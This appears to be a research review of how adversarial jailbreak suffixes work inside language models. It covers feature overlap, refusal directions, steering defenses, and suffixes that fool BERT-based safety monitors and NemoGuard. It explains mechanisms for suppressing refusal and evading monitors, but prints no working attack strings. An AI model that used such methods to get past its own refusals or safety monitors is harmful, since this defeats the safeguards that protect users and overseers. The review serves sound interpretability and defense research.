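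If one suffix most strongly activates entries 1 to 5 and another activates entries 3 to 7, they share three of the seven entries activated by either, so the index is 3/7, or 0.43. The index averaged 0.36 for two suffixes and 0.09 for a suffix and a random text. For sets of equal size, this means two suffixes share about half of their entries, while a suffix and a random text share about a sixth. Suffixes from the same model family overlapped more than those from different families. Saiyed and colleagues conclude that attacks converge on a shared set of features, and that this explains why the attacks transfer.

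The figures in the paper's appendix make the conclusion look weaker, because they also give the overlap between two random texts. These are the results for GCG suffixes:

| Model and dictionary | Two suffixes | Two random texts | A suffix and a random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Llama 8B | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

Llama is the only model in which two suffixes clearly have more in common than two random texts. The pattern was the same for BEAST, a search method that doesn't use gradients. An index of 0.36 is therefore unremarkable in itself, and probably reflects how similar any texts of the same kind are.

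Suffixes and random texts activate different entries, but how to interpret this difference depends on the kind of random text. If the random texts are ordinary sentences, suffixes might differ from them only in being nonsense, with stray punctuation or abrupt changes of language. Randomly drawn tokens are nonsense too, so a low overlap with them would suggest that suffixes share something more specific. A better control would be failed suffixes, or strings that the same search found for a harmless target, as in the work of Cherepanova and Zou, because these would look like successful suffixes without having their effect.

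The higher overlap within families may also arise because models in one family usually share a vocabulary, so their suffixes are built from the same tokens. Each comparison uses only one model's dictionary, so it can show that suffixes from several sources affect Gemma in similar ways, but not that Gemma and Llama have the same features.

GCG suffixes also transferred poorly, with a median success rate of 8.75% on models other than their source. Without any suffix, the six models answered between 13.8% and 52.8% of the harmful requests. If the same judge scored both sets of replies, adding another model's suffix usually made the attack less successful.

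### Passing the attack through the dictionary

Saiyed and colleagues also replaced the activation at one layer of the running model with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The attacker could still compute gradients through the altered model, but the median success rate of GCG suffixes optimized directly on the model being tested fell from 55% to 19%. The success rate of BEAST, which doesn't use gradients, fell from 19% to 10%, so the defense doesn't work only by making gradients less useful to the attacker.

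The cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps of the search rose from 0.50 to 0.80 in Llama 8B and from 0.53 to 0.76 in Gemma 9B, while the attacker's loss stayed higher in both. Saiyed and colleagues take this to mean that the search stagnates, with the gradient pointing the same way at each step while the loss improves little. They also propose that the autoencoder compresses the gradients into fewer dimensions, but only the Llama results support this. The effective number of dimensions fell from 1.88 to 1.72 in Llama and hardly changed in Gemma.

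The experiment also tests whether the attack works through the shared dictionary entries. The reconstruction keeps only the active entries, so an attack that worked through them should still succeed after reconstruction. Suffixes optimized on the unmodified models succeeded on 59.4% of requests to those models, but on only 17.5% once the autoencoder was in place. That is only slightly more than the 16.0% that the altered models answered without a suffix.

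Attacks succeeded more often when the autoencoder kept more active entries. In Gemma 9B, suffixes from the unmodified model succeeded 0.9% of the time with a dictionary that kept about 11 active entries, and 21.2% of the time with one that kept about 310. The effect of a suffix may be spread over many weakly active features, like the small overlaps that add up in the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues. It may also lie partly outside the dictionary. In either case, a list of the most active entries could leave out much of what makes the suffix work.

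The autoencoder also changes the models' behavior when there is no suffix, which makes the result harder to interpret. Gemma 9B's rate of harmful replies fell from 29.6% to 1.8%, while Llama 8B's rose from 18.8% to 26.1%. A poor reconstruction could weaken an attack for reasons unrelated to how the attack works.

### Concepts that suffixes shift

*From Stories to Features* avoids the labeling problem by choosing its concepts in advance. The researchers defined 1,036 pairs of opposites related to AI safety, such as honesty and deception, and had language models write about 2 million short stories. The stories came in matched pairs that shared a setup and differed only in which side of the contrast they expressed. Each pair of opposites gave one concept vector.

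They then optimized suffixes separately for three models and recorded the average activation at the last template token, just before the reply, with and without the suffix. The table shows results for AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests. The largest shift is the biggest drop in cosine similarity for any of the concepts.

| Model | Success without suffix | Success with suffix | Largest shift |
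|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.5% | 56.9% | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5% | 38.1% | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.6% | 9.8% | 0.15 |

In Qwen, the ten largest shifts all went from resisting some kind of misuse to going along with it. One went from refusing to help with biological weapons to helping, and another from resisting hypothetical framings to accepting them. The third largest went from rejecting harmful requests written in cipher to fulfilling them. The researchers present this as interpretable structure in a string that people can't read.

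The vector can't show that the model treats the suffix as a coded message. Both sides of the pair are about ciphered requests, so the subtraction should largely cancel the cipher and leave the contrast between fulfilling and rejecting. The margins are also tiny, with shifts of 0.196, 0.193 and 0.190 for the second, third and fourth concepts. A better candidate is the pair that contrasts applying a policy to plain text with complying with encoded requests, since only one side involves encoding, although this pair still mixes encoding with compliance. It came seventh in Qwen and was also among the ten largest shifts in the other two models on a second set of requests.

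The 1,036 vectors are far from independent. Six directions account for 64% of the variation among the Qwen vectors, and the largest of these roughly separates good from bad. A single push away from refusal could therefore show up as dozens of specific shifts. This may explain why Llama's largest shifts include moves from inclusive to exclusive design and from guilt to innocence, which have no obvious connection to a jailbreak.

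A large shift also doesn't guarantee that the attack works. Gemma's largest shift matched Llama's, although the suffixes succeeded about a quarter as often on Gemma. The averages combine successful and failed attacks, so we can't tell from them which shifts go with success. The shifts are also measured against the bare request, which doesn't separate the effect of an attack from the effect of appending any text. Arditi and colleagues controlled for this in their own study of one suffix by adding random suffixes of the same length.

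### Steering against the shifts

To test whether these directions matter, the researchers chose the five concepts that shifted most at a layer about 80% of the way through each model. They then pushed the activation at the last template token back toward the safe end of each pair, one concept at a time. Each push was half as long as the activation. The StrongREJECT judge model scored the replies from 0 to 1, where 1 is fully harmful.

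| Model | Suffix, no steering | Steering along a shifted concept | Steering in a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

The random directions, which served as a control, produced about a third of the total reduction in Qwen, so a push of this size disrupts the attack to some extent whatever its direction. The rest of the reduction in Qwen, and nearly all of it in Llama, depended on the concepts. The effect was small in Gemma, where few attacks had worked to begin with.

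The steering was also fairly selective and didn't make the models refuse everything. On 100 harmless requests, the judge found no safety refusals from Llama or Gemma, and Qwen refused 0.6% of the time.

This is good evidence that the directions influence harmful replies in two of the models, but weaker evidence that the suffix works by moving activations along them, because pushing hard enough toward refusal could stop an attack that works in some other way. A more direct test would return each projection to its value without the suffix and check whether the model refuses again. The reverse test would add the measured shift to the activations for a request without a suffix and check whether the model complies.

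### A shared arrangement of concepts

The same vectors provide some of the best evidence that separately developed models have corresponding features. Each model has its own coordinates, so the researchers compared the relations between concepts instead of the vectors themselves. For each concept, they ranked the other 1,035 by cosine similarity in two models and correlated the rankings. The median correlation, averaged over the three pairs of models, was 0.987. The six main directions also matched in order across models, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.99.

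This is what we would expect if the models had corresponding features in different coordinates. Part of the agreement could come from the stories, since every model read the same ones. Concepts whose stories use similar words would have similar vectors in almost any system that processes text, and a simple classifier based on word counts could tell the two sides of a typical pair apart almost perfectly. However, the vectors probably capture more than a few distinctive words. For ten pairs, the researchers replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with bland nouns such as "thing", and eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 to the originals. Comparing the models' arrangement of the concepts with one computed from word counts alone would show how much the models add.

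Even if the models share this arrangement, the suffixes didn't move them to the same place in it. On AdvBench, the ten concepts that shifted most in Qwen included none of Llama's top ten and three of Gemma's. Top-ten lists are a crude comparison because so many vectors are similar, and correlating all 1,036 shifts across models would be more reliable. The suffixes also differed between models. Testing whether shared geometry is connected to transfer would require running the same suffixes on two models and comparing the shifts from those that transfer with the shifts from those that don't.

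### Convergent neurons in safety classifiers

The clearest case of attacks converging on the same features comes from safety classifiers, which label text instead of writing replies. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, studied GCG attacks on four classifiers from the BERT family of fairly small models. The researchers replaced internal activations and observed how the label changed, which tests for causation rather than correlation. In all four classifiers, the attack's effect first arose in early-layer MLPs at the suffix positions, and attention then carried it to the rest of the text.

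Independently optimized attacks converged on a small, interpretable set of neurons in those MLP steps. The researchers worked out what these neurons respond to and used that to write readable texts that fooled the classifiers. The texts also fooled NemoGuard safety monitors, which are about ten times larger.

The readable texts make this more convincing than a measurement of overlap, because the interpretation of the feature predicted new attacks that contained no optimized tokens. Wallace and colleagues made a similar prediction when they built triggers from word statistics in the training data, and the cause may be the same. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that safety monitors often rely on keywords that happen to correlate with a label in their training data. Monitors trained on similar data could easily learn the same shortcuts.

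The finding also qualifies the general-mechanism account in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) and related work, which focuses on how suffixes capture attention. In the classifiers, attention carried the effect, but the effect came from specific neurons, so the two accounts describe different stages of one process.

It's uncertain whether chat models work this way. A classifier has only a few possible outputs, so a few shortcuts may be enough to change its answer, whereas a jailbreak has to make the model write a whole cooperative reply. BERT models let every position read the entire text, so a suffix can alter how the model represents the request before it, while in a chat model the suffix can affect only later positions.

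### Harm features and refusal features

Yeo and colleagues describe in more detail what an attack suppresses in chat models. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they started with the ten dictionary entries in each layer whose directions are closest to the refusal direction. They used gradients to estimate how much each entry affects the first token of the reply, and kept the 20 with the largest effect. Multiplying the activity of these entries by a negative number made the models answer harmful requests.

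Yeo and colleagues tested seven categories of harmful request and found 7 entries in Gemma and 10 in Llama that mattered for all of them. They treat these entries as refusal features, and the entries specific to certain categories as harm features. Reversing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by about half in both models, while reversing random entries reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. Recognizing harm therefore seems to be a separate step that helps trigger refusal.

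They then took harmful requests reworded to look innocent and compared each with a plainly harmful version. The table shows how much less active the features were in the reworded versions.

| Model | Outcome of the attack | Drop in refusal features | Drop in harm features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Succeeded | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Failed | 18% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Succeeded | 40% | 10% |
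| Llama-3.1-8B | Failed | 10% | 5% |

Splitting the attacks by outcome, which the concept-vector study didn't do, shows that the activity of the refusal features drops sharply when an attack succeeds. In Llama, the harm features stayed mostly active even in successful attacks, as if the model still represented the harm but no longer refused.

GCG did not work on Gemma or Llama, so Yeo and colleagues used readable suffixes from another search method, with framing words such as "fictional". These suffixes reduced the activity of refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, reversing the harm features had little further effect when such a word was present, which suggests that the word interrupts the same path from harm to refusal. The ordinary meaning of a framing word could explain this, so the result may not extend to nonsense suffixes.

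The method is also somewhat circular. The search began with entries close to the refusal direction, so the drop in those entries isn't independent of the drop along that direction. An attack that worked through unrelated features would be hard to detect this way.

### Why removing features can fail

Wagle and colleagues tested whether a few features cause attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat to succeed, in which case removing those features should restore refusal. They built attribution graphs for 30 pairs of harmless and attacking prompts and found the features that were active only under attack. Setting the three strongest of these features to zero did not restore refusal in any of the four attacks that had succeeded.

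Wagle and colleagues conclude that attacks spread their effect over many features, some of which can compensate for others. That would fit the autoencoder results, in which attacks weakened as the dictionary kept fewer active entries. But the test covered only four cases. Even if removing the features worked 30% of the time, it would fail in all four about a quarter of the time ($0.7^4 \approx 0.24$). The three features held only about 15% of the activation that appeared under attack, and the graphs covered only the first six of 32 layers. In one of those layers, the dictionary captured only 21% of the variation in the activations.

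The experiment also didn't test any optimized suffixes. All 30 attacks were hand-written, and the four that worked moved from a harmless topic to a harmful one, in one case from cooking through chemistry to explosives. Features found for one kind of attack may not matter for another. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* examined 10,800 attempts from 35 attack methods and trained classifiers to predict success from a model's activations. The classifiers were accurate on the methods they were trained on but did poorly on new ones.

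The choice of comparison is also a problem. The attack moved from cooking to explosives, but the harmless prompt it was compared with only asked about cooking. The features that appeared only in the attack could therefore have represented chemistry or explosives and played no role in overcoming refusal. Deleting them might even make refusal less likely by hiding the harmful part of the request. The natural comparison for a suffix is the same harmful request without the suffix.

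Wagle and colleagues acknowledge that they picked features by strength of activation, which doesn't measure effect on the reply. Yeo and colleagues picked theirs partly by estimated effect, and could change refusal with 20 of them. Setting a feature to zero is also a crude way to remove it. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) points out that zero can be an abnormal value that causes unrelated disturbances, so it replaces each neuron's activation with its average on safe requests. It then repeats the search, because backup neurons may take over from those removed. None of these studies applied that procedure to an optimized suffix on a chat model. Doing so could show whether the features that several suffixes share are also the ones that make them work.

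## Measurements along the refusal direction

Projecting an activation onto the refusal direction gives a single number, so researchers can compare thousands of suffixes without interpreting a dictionary of features. However, this number doesn't capture a suffix's effects in other directions.

### One suffix in one small model

Arditi and colleagues measured activations along the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest of their 13 models. They found one suffix that overcame the model's refusals and added it to each of 128 harmful requests. As controls, they ran each request alone and with a random suffix of the same length. They also ran 128 harmless requests for comparison.

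At each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last template token. It was high for harmful requests and stayed high with random suffixes. The optimized suffix reduced it to roughly the level of the harmless requests.

They then looked for the parts of the model responsible for the drop. Each attention step consists of several attention heads, which decide separately how much to read from each earlier position. Because the residual stream is a running total, its component along the refusal direction is the sum of what each part of the model has added. Let $o_c$ be the output of part $c$ (a head or an MLP step) at the last position, $x^{(1)}$ the embedding there, and $L$ the number of layers. Then

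$$\hat{r}^{\mathsf{T}} x^{(L+1)} = \hat{r}^{\mathsf{T}} x^{(1)} + \sum_c \hat{r}^{\mathsf{T}} o_c$$

Arditi and colleagues picked the eight attention heads that contributed most along the refusal direction when the model processed harmful requests. With the optimized suffix, these heads contributed much less than they did with random suffixes, and their attention moved from the request to the suffix.

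This fits the general-mechanism account, in which a suffix draws attention away from the request. But attention heads weight tokens by comparing their features, so a suffix may draw the attention of these eight heads because it activates the specific features they respond to. Showing that the shift in attention causes the drop would also require an experiment that blocks the attention.

The effect is consistent across the 128 requests, but Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they analyzed only one model and one suffix. They chose the suffix because it worked well. The model, Qwen 1.8B, is also small, and its safety training used fine-tuning without preference optimization. Meade and colleagues found that models trained this way are much easier to attack with suffixes.

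### Restoring the refusal component

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, studied many more attacks, using GCG and three other methods with 400 harmful requests on three chat models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma families. For each method, they averaged the shifts that successful attacks caused in the activation at the end of the user's turn. In all but the earliest layers, the average shift pointed against the refusal direction far more than chance would predict.

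They then let the attacks run but reset the component along the refusal direction:

$$h' = h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\mathsf{T}}h + \bar{r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average component for the same requests without an attack. If an attack has lowered the component from 8 to 2, this operation restores it to about 8 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The success rates of all four attacks fell sharply in all three models, and the quality of the models' text did not decline.

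The study of concept vectors lacked a test of this kind. The result is good evidence that GCG suffixes work only when the component along the refusal direction is low. As in that study, though, pushing the model back toward refusal could override an attack even if it had also made important changes elsewhere.

In Llama and Mistral, the cosine similarity between the average shift and the reversed refusal direction never exceeded about 0.5. The part of the shift along that direction therefore made up at most about a quarter (0.5²) of the shift's squared length, and the rest lay in other directions.

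### Push and orthogonal shift

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, measured both parts of the shift and asked how well they predict success. They used 100 harmful requests and four chat models. For Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, they ran GCG 100 times per request, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. To save computation, they used one existing suffix per request for Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. They then tried the suffixes on other requests, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as judge.

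Let $v$ be the refusal direction, $a_i$ the activation for request $i$ alone, and $a_{ij}$ the activation for the same request with suffix $j$. The refusal connectivity of a request is $a_i \cdot v$, which measures how strongly the request activates the refusal direction by itself. The suffix push is the amount by which the suffix lowers this value:

$$\Delta_{ij} = a_i \cdot v - a_{ij} \cdot v$$

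The orthogonal shift is the length of the rest of the movement. If $p(a) = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$ is the part of an activation that lies along $v$, then

$$\delta_{ij} = \big\lVert \big(a_{ij} - p(a_{ij})\big) - \big(a_i - p(a_i)\big) \big\rVert$$

For example, let $v$ be (1, 0) and suppose a suffix moves the activation from (4, 1) to (1, 5). The component along $v$ starts at 4, which is the refusal connectivity, and falls to 1, so the push is 3. The parts orthogonal to $v$ are (0, 1) before and (0, 5) after, so the orthogonal shift is 4.

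If the suffix had moved the activation to (1, −3) instead, the orthogonal shift would also have been 4. Orthogonal shift measures how far an activation moves away from the line of the refusal direction, but not which way. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two suffixes can have the same orthogonal shift and move the activation in unrelated directions. A link between orthogonal shift and success therefore doesn't mean that successful suffixes change the same features.

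### How well the measurements predict success

Within each model, some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A suffix could fail on the request it was optimized for but work on others. To explain the pattern, Ball and colleagues fitted logistic regressions, which predict the odds that a given suffix works on a given request. They standardized the measurements, so an increase of one standard deviation in a measurement with coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta}$. The table gives each measurement's coefficient from a regression on that measurement alone and from a regression on all three.

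| | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −0.12 / −1.43 | −0.28 / −1.37 | 0.21 / −0.22 | −0.06 / −0.30 |
| Suffix push | 1.21 / 2.46 | −0.05 / 1.12 | 1.53 / 1.34 | 0.93 / 0.88 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.97 / 0.17 | 0.29 / 0.27 | 2.00 / 1.20 | 0.82 / 0.46 |
| Pseudo R² (all three) | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

In the joint regressions, a larger push and a larger orthogonal shift were associated with more attack success in all four models. Requests with higher connectivity were harder to attack, except in Llama 2, where the coefficient was not distinguishable from zero. Push had the largest coefficient in every model except Vicuna, where the coefficient for connectivity was slightly larger in magnitude.

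The other exception is that push, taken alone, had a slightly negative coefficient in Vicuna. This is probably because requests that strongly activate the refusal direction are harder to attack but also tend to show a larger push, since their activation can fall further. When the regression includes connectivity, push has the expected effect.

The practical size of the effects differs between models. In Qwen, the joint regression implies a success rate of about 8% for a suffix and request with average measurements, and about 50% if the push is one standard deviation higher. In Llama 3.2, the same change raises the rate only from about 1% to 2.5%.

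Pseudo R² compares a regression with one that always predicts the average success rate, and a value of 0 means no improvement. The values here are low to moderate, from 0.07 to 0.28, so the three predictors leave much of the variation in suffix success unexplained. The coefficients for Qwen and Llama 3.2 come from 800,000 pairs of a suffix and a request, but the same suffixes and requests recur across pairs, so the data provide much less evidence than 800,000 independent pairs would.

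Ball and colleagues also tested whether a suffix is more likely to transfer between requests with similar meanings. Similarity mostly had a small positive effect. For Llama 2, the effect was negative when they measured similarity with the model's own activations and positive when they used a separate model. Adding similarity to the joint regression raised the pseudo R² for Vicuna from 0.07 to 0.12 and hardly changed it for the other models. The weak effect suggests that suffixes act mainly on something more general than the subject of the request, possibly refusal itself.

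### Transfer and attempts to use the measurements

Suffixes optimized on Llama 3.2 transferred to Qwen better than Qwen's suffixes transferred to Llama 3.2. The similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference. Ball and colleagues point out that Llama 3.2 is harder to attack, which fits the evidence from other tests that transfer depends heavily on how vulnerable the target is.

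For transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the regression looked much like the one for Qwen alone, with coefficients of −1.43 for connectivity, 1.12 for push and 0.93 for orthogonal shift. For transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2, no coefficient was statistically significant, probably because so few suffixes worked. These regressions don't test the shared-features account's more specific prediction that suffixes that push hard against the refusal direction in one model should also do so in the other.

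Correlations can't show that push causes success, so Ball and colleagues tried to change the quantities they had measured. First they had Vicuna rephrase each request in ten ways. Rephrasings that activated the refusal direction more strongly were harder to attack, as predicted, but the correlations were only −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2. Vicuna could also recast requests as hypothetical scenarios, which may affect refusal for other reasons.

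They then added a term to the attacker's loss that rewards push, and tested it on 20 requests to Llama 3.2. The success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six weights for the new term. A similar term for orthogonal shift raised it from 1.45% to 2.65%, or from 29 to 53 successes out of 2,000. Choosing the best of six results somewhat exaggerates such gains. With either term, the heaviest weights lowered the success rate below its starting level. Maximizing push is therefore clearly not enough for an attack to succeed. This doesn't prove that push is unimportant, because a heavy weight also makes the search put less emphasis on making the target opening probable.

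### What the orthogonal shift counts against

In the joint regressions, when two suffixes had the same push on the same request, the one with the larger orthogonal shift, meaning it moved the activation further in other directions, was more likely to succeed. The difference was small in Qwen and Vicuna, but in Llama 2 orthogonal shift mattered almost as much as push. If a single direction decided whether the model refuses, the two suffixes should be equally successful.

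The one-direction account could still be correct, for instance because the measured direction is only an estimate. Suppose refusal depends on the direction (0.8, 0.6), but the researcher's estimate is (1, 0). A suffix that moves the activation 5 units against the true direction changes it by (−4, −3). The researcher would record a push of 4 and an orthogonal shift of 3, and both would predict success even though refusal depends on only one direction.

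A large orthogonal shift may also just reflect a powerful suffix. A suffix that captures a lot of attention will change much of what the model represents at the template tokens, and some of those changes may not affect refusal. The regressions are therefore good evidence that push along the measured direction does not fully describe what suffixes do. Researchers have to intervene on the other directions to find out whether refusal itself depends on more than one.

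### Refusal as a cone of directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients, rather than subtracting averages, to search for refusal vectors in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They looked for vectors that cause refusal when added and prevent it when removed, and whose removal changes replies to harmless requests as little as possible.

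They then searched for whole regions of such vectors. Given perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ of length 1, the cone they define contains every combination with no negative weights:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \geq 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

With $b_1 = (1, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$, the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. The weights can't be negative because a reversed vector would work against refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, but as the number of dimensions grew, more of the vectors sampled from a cone were ineffective. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported cones with more dimensions.

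Perpendicular vectors could still affect the same mechanism. If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular and $v$ has length 1, removing $v$ from an activation $x$ leaves the component along $r$ unchanged at that point, because $r^{\mathsf{T}}(x - vv^{\mathsf{T}}x) = r^{\mathsf{T}}x$. But later layers compute new activations from the altered one. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the model expressed the other less strongly in later layers. This is another reason the orthogonal shift may not refute the one-direction account, since a shift perpendicular to the refusal direction at one layer may reduce the component along that direction in later layers.

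For this reason, Wollschläger and colleagues set a stricter condition, called representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. They still found several directions that controlled refusal, each independent of the usual refusal direction and of one another, though each one they added was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four of them together produced more harmful answers than removing the usual direction did. This is stronger evidence against the one-direction account than the regressions are, because it comes from interventions. However, they note that they optimized all the directions for the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

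They also tested whether text can act on these directions by running GCG with an extra loss term that rewards lowering activation along the first of the independent directions. The suffixes lowered it substantially and overcame refusal 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. A string of tokens can therefore act on a refusal direction other than the usual one. These suffixes were optimized for that effect, though, so ordinary suffixes may not have it.

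*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports how GCG suffixes affect a version of Llama 3 8B trained to refuse through several directions. GCG reduced activity along all five of the directions studied by 10–15%. Two other attack methods, AutoDAN and PAIR, reduced it by 53–58% along the first two directions and by 25–45% along the other three. Ordinary chat models may respond differently because this model was deliberately built to have redundant refusal directions.

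### One direction or many?

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet steering with any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused. An analysis with sparse autoencoders suggested that this is because the categories share a core of refusal features and have additional features that affect the style of the refusal.

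*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), by contrast, found that a single direction fits refusals of harmful requests quite well. Steering against it left replies to harmless requests unaffected and reduced refusals of harmful ones from 68% to 20%, so one direction can explain most refusals but not all.

*Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) found that adding a moderate amount of the refusal direction to Qwen2.5-7B stopped the model from giving any answers, but it took four times as much to produce explicit refusals 84% of the time. At intermediate strengths, many replies were neither answers nor clear refusals. A suffix that lowers the component along this direction may remove an obstacle to answering, but the answer must come from something else.

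### Harmfulness and refusal

The refusal direction may also combine the model's representations of harmfulness and refusal, and suffixes may affect the two differently. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token. To separate harmfulness from refusal, they used cases in which the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. In these cases, activations at the last instruction token clustered by whether the request was harmful, and activations at the last template token clustered by whether the model refused it.

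The model appears to represent harmfulness at the end of the instruction and determine refusal in the template tokens. Zhao, Huang and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the last template token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only around 0.1.

To test what the directions do, they asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the two directions differ, but weaker evidence that adding the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm intact, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. The refusal direction also produced "No" for a request about making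 a bomb.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally moved activations away from refusal, while some kinds of prompt left the harmfulness signal strong. In *HARC* (2026), Chua, Wu and colleagues found three patterns in Llama 3.1 8B. A persona attack lowered the refusal component and left the harmfulness component high. An attack hidden in code lowered both. PAIR, which has another model reword the request, lowered the harmfulness component but left the refusal component active.

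The result for PAIR fits poorly with the paper's own summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. It also seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that PAIR moves activations against the refusal direction. The difference may be due to where the direction was measured. Yu and colleagues took theirs at the end of the user's turn, so it may be closer to what Chua and colleagues call harmfulness.

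How much the two directions differ depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, they were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in later layers. The two signals may also be hard to separate in practice. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) built both directions in much the same way and found that their readings rose and fell together. Harmful requests that the model answered had refusal readings 2.5 to 3.1 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, compared with 6.3 to 8.3 for those it refused. The harmfulness readings were also lower for the requests that the model answered.

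### Does a suffix hide the harm?

The distinction helps explain a conflict between Arditi and colleagues and an earlier paper, *Representation Engineering* (2023), also led by Andy Zou. *Representation Engineering* found that Vicuna-13B's representation of harmfulness persists when a suffix is added. The researchers used 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions to find a direction that separated the two kinds with over 90% accuracy on new examples. Accuracy stayed above 90% with a suffix that made the model comply with most harmful requests. They concluded that the model still recognizes the harm and that something else makes it comply. Arditi and colleagues note the contrast with their own finding that a suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction.

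The conflict comes partly from the measures. Classifier accuracy shows whether harmful and harmless requests can still be separated, but not whether their readings have moved. Suppose harmless requests have an average reading of 0, harmful ones average 10, and the classifier's threshold is 5. A suffix that lowers every harmful reading by 3 could leave accuracy almost unchanged, even though it shrinks the gap between the averages by 30%.

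This can't be the whole explanation, because in Qwen the suffix brought harmful requests down to about the level of harmless ones. If the same had happened along the Vicuna direction, the classifier should have failed. Either the two models respond differently or the two directions represent different things. If the Vicuna direction mostly represents harmfulness and the Qwen direction mostly represents refusal, both results can be right. Yeo and colleagues similarly found that harm features in Llama stayed mostly active even when attacks succeeded.

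Where researchers measure harmfulness in the prompt also matters. A suffix can affect only the positions after the request, so a measurement at the request's own tokens would stay the same no matter how well the suffix worked. A measurement at the last token of the whole instruction can change, because that token is part of the suffix when one is attached.

*Representation Engineering* also tested an intervention on Vicuna, which refused only 16% of harmful requests with the suffix attached. When the researchers amplified the harmfulness signal in activations that already showed it, the model refused 83% and still followed 92% of harmless instructions. The suffix had therefore left enough of the signal to amplify, and the link from harmfulness to refusal still worked. Settling the conflict would require running the same suffixes on one model and measuring both directions at both positions.

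### Suffixes aimed at the refusal direction

In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) optimized suffixes for Llama-2-7B-Chat to suppress the refusal direction, rather than to make the model begin its reply with a chosen opening. Different versions of the attack suppressed the direction in different places. The table shows the share of replies without a refusal phrase and the share that two classifiers judged harmful.

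| Attack | No refusal phrase | Harmful (Llama Guard) | Harmful (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix aimed at one layer and one position | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Suffix aimed at one layer, all positions | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| Suffix aimed at all layers, one position | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix aimed at all layers and positions | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Standard GCG suffix | 76% | 0% | 0% |
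| Ablating the direction, without a suffix | 98% | 54% | 62% |

By the first two measures, suppressing refusal everywhere worked better than suppressing it at one site. Cakar and colleagues suggest that refusal is distributed across the model's layers and positions, but they add that the broader target may simply give the search a richer gradient.

The results are weak evidence for a distributed representation. The check for refusal phrases is unreliable here because it counted 39% of replies as successes with no suffix, when neither classifier found any harm. By the HarmBench classifier, the suffix aimed at a single site did better, with 4% against 1%. If a distributed representation explained the advantage, widening the target to either all positions or all layers should have helped somewhat, but both did worse than the single site. The table also reports only one suffix for each version,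 so chance in the search could explain differences of this size.

"Distributed" also means something different here than in the work on cones. Cakar and colleagues used the same vector at every layer. The residual stream carries information forward from layer to layer, so even a refusal signal along a single direction would appear at many sites. The experiment therefore can't show whether refusal has several directions.

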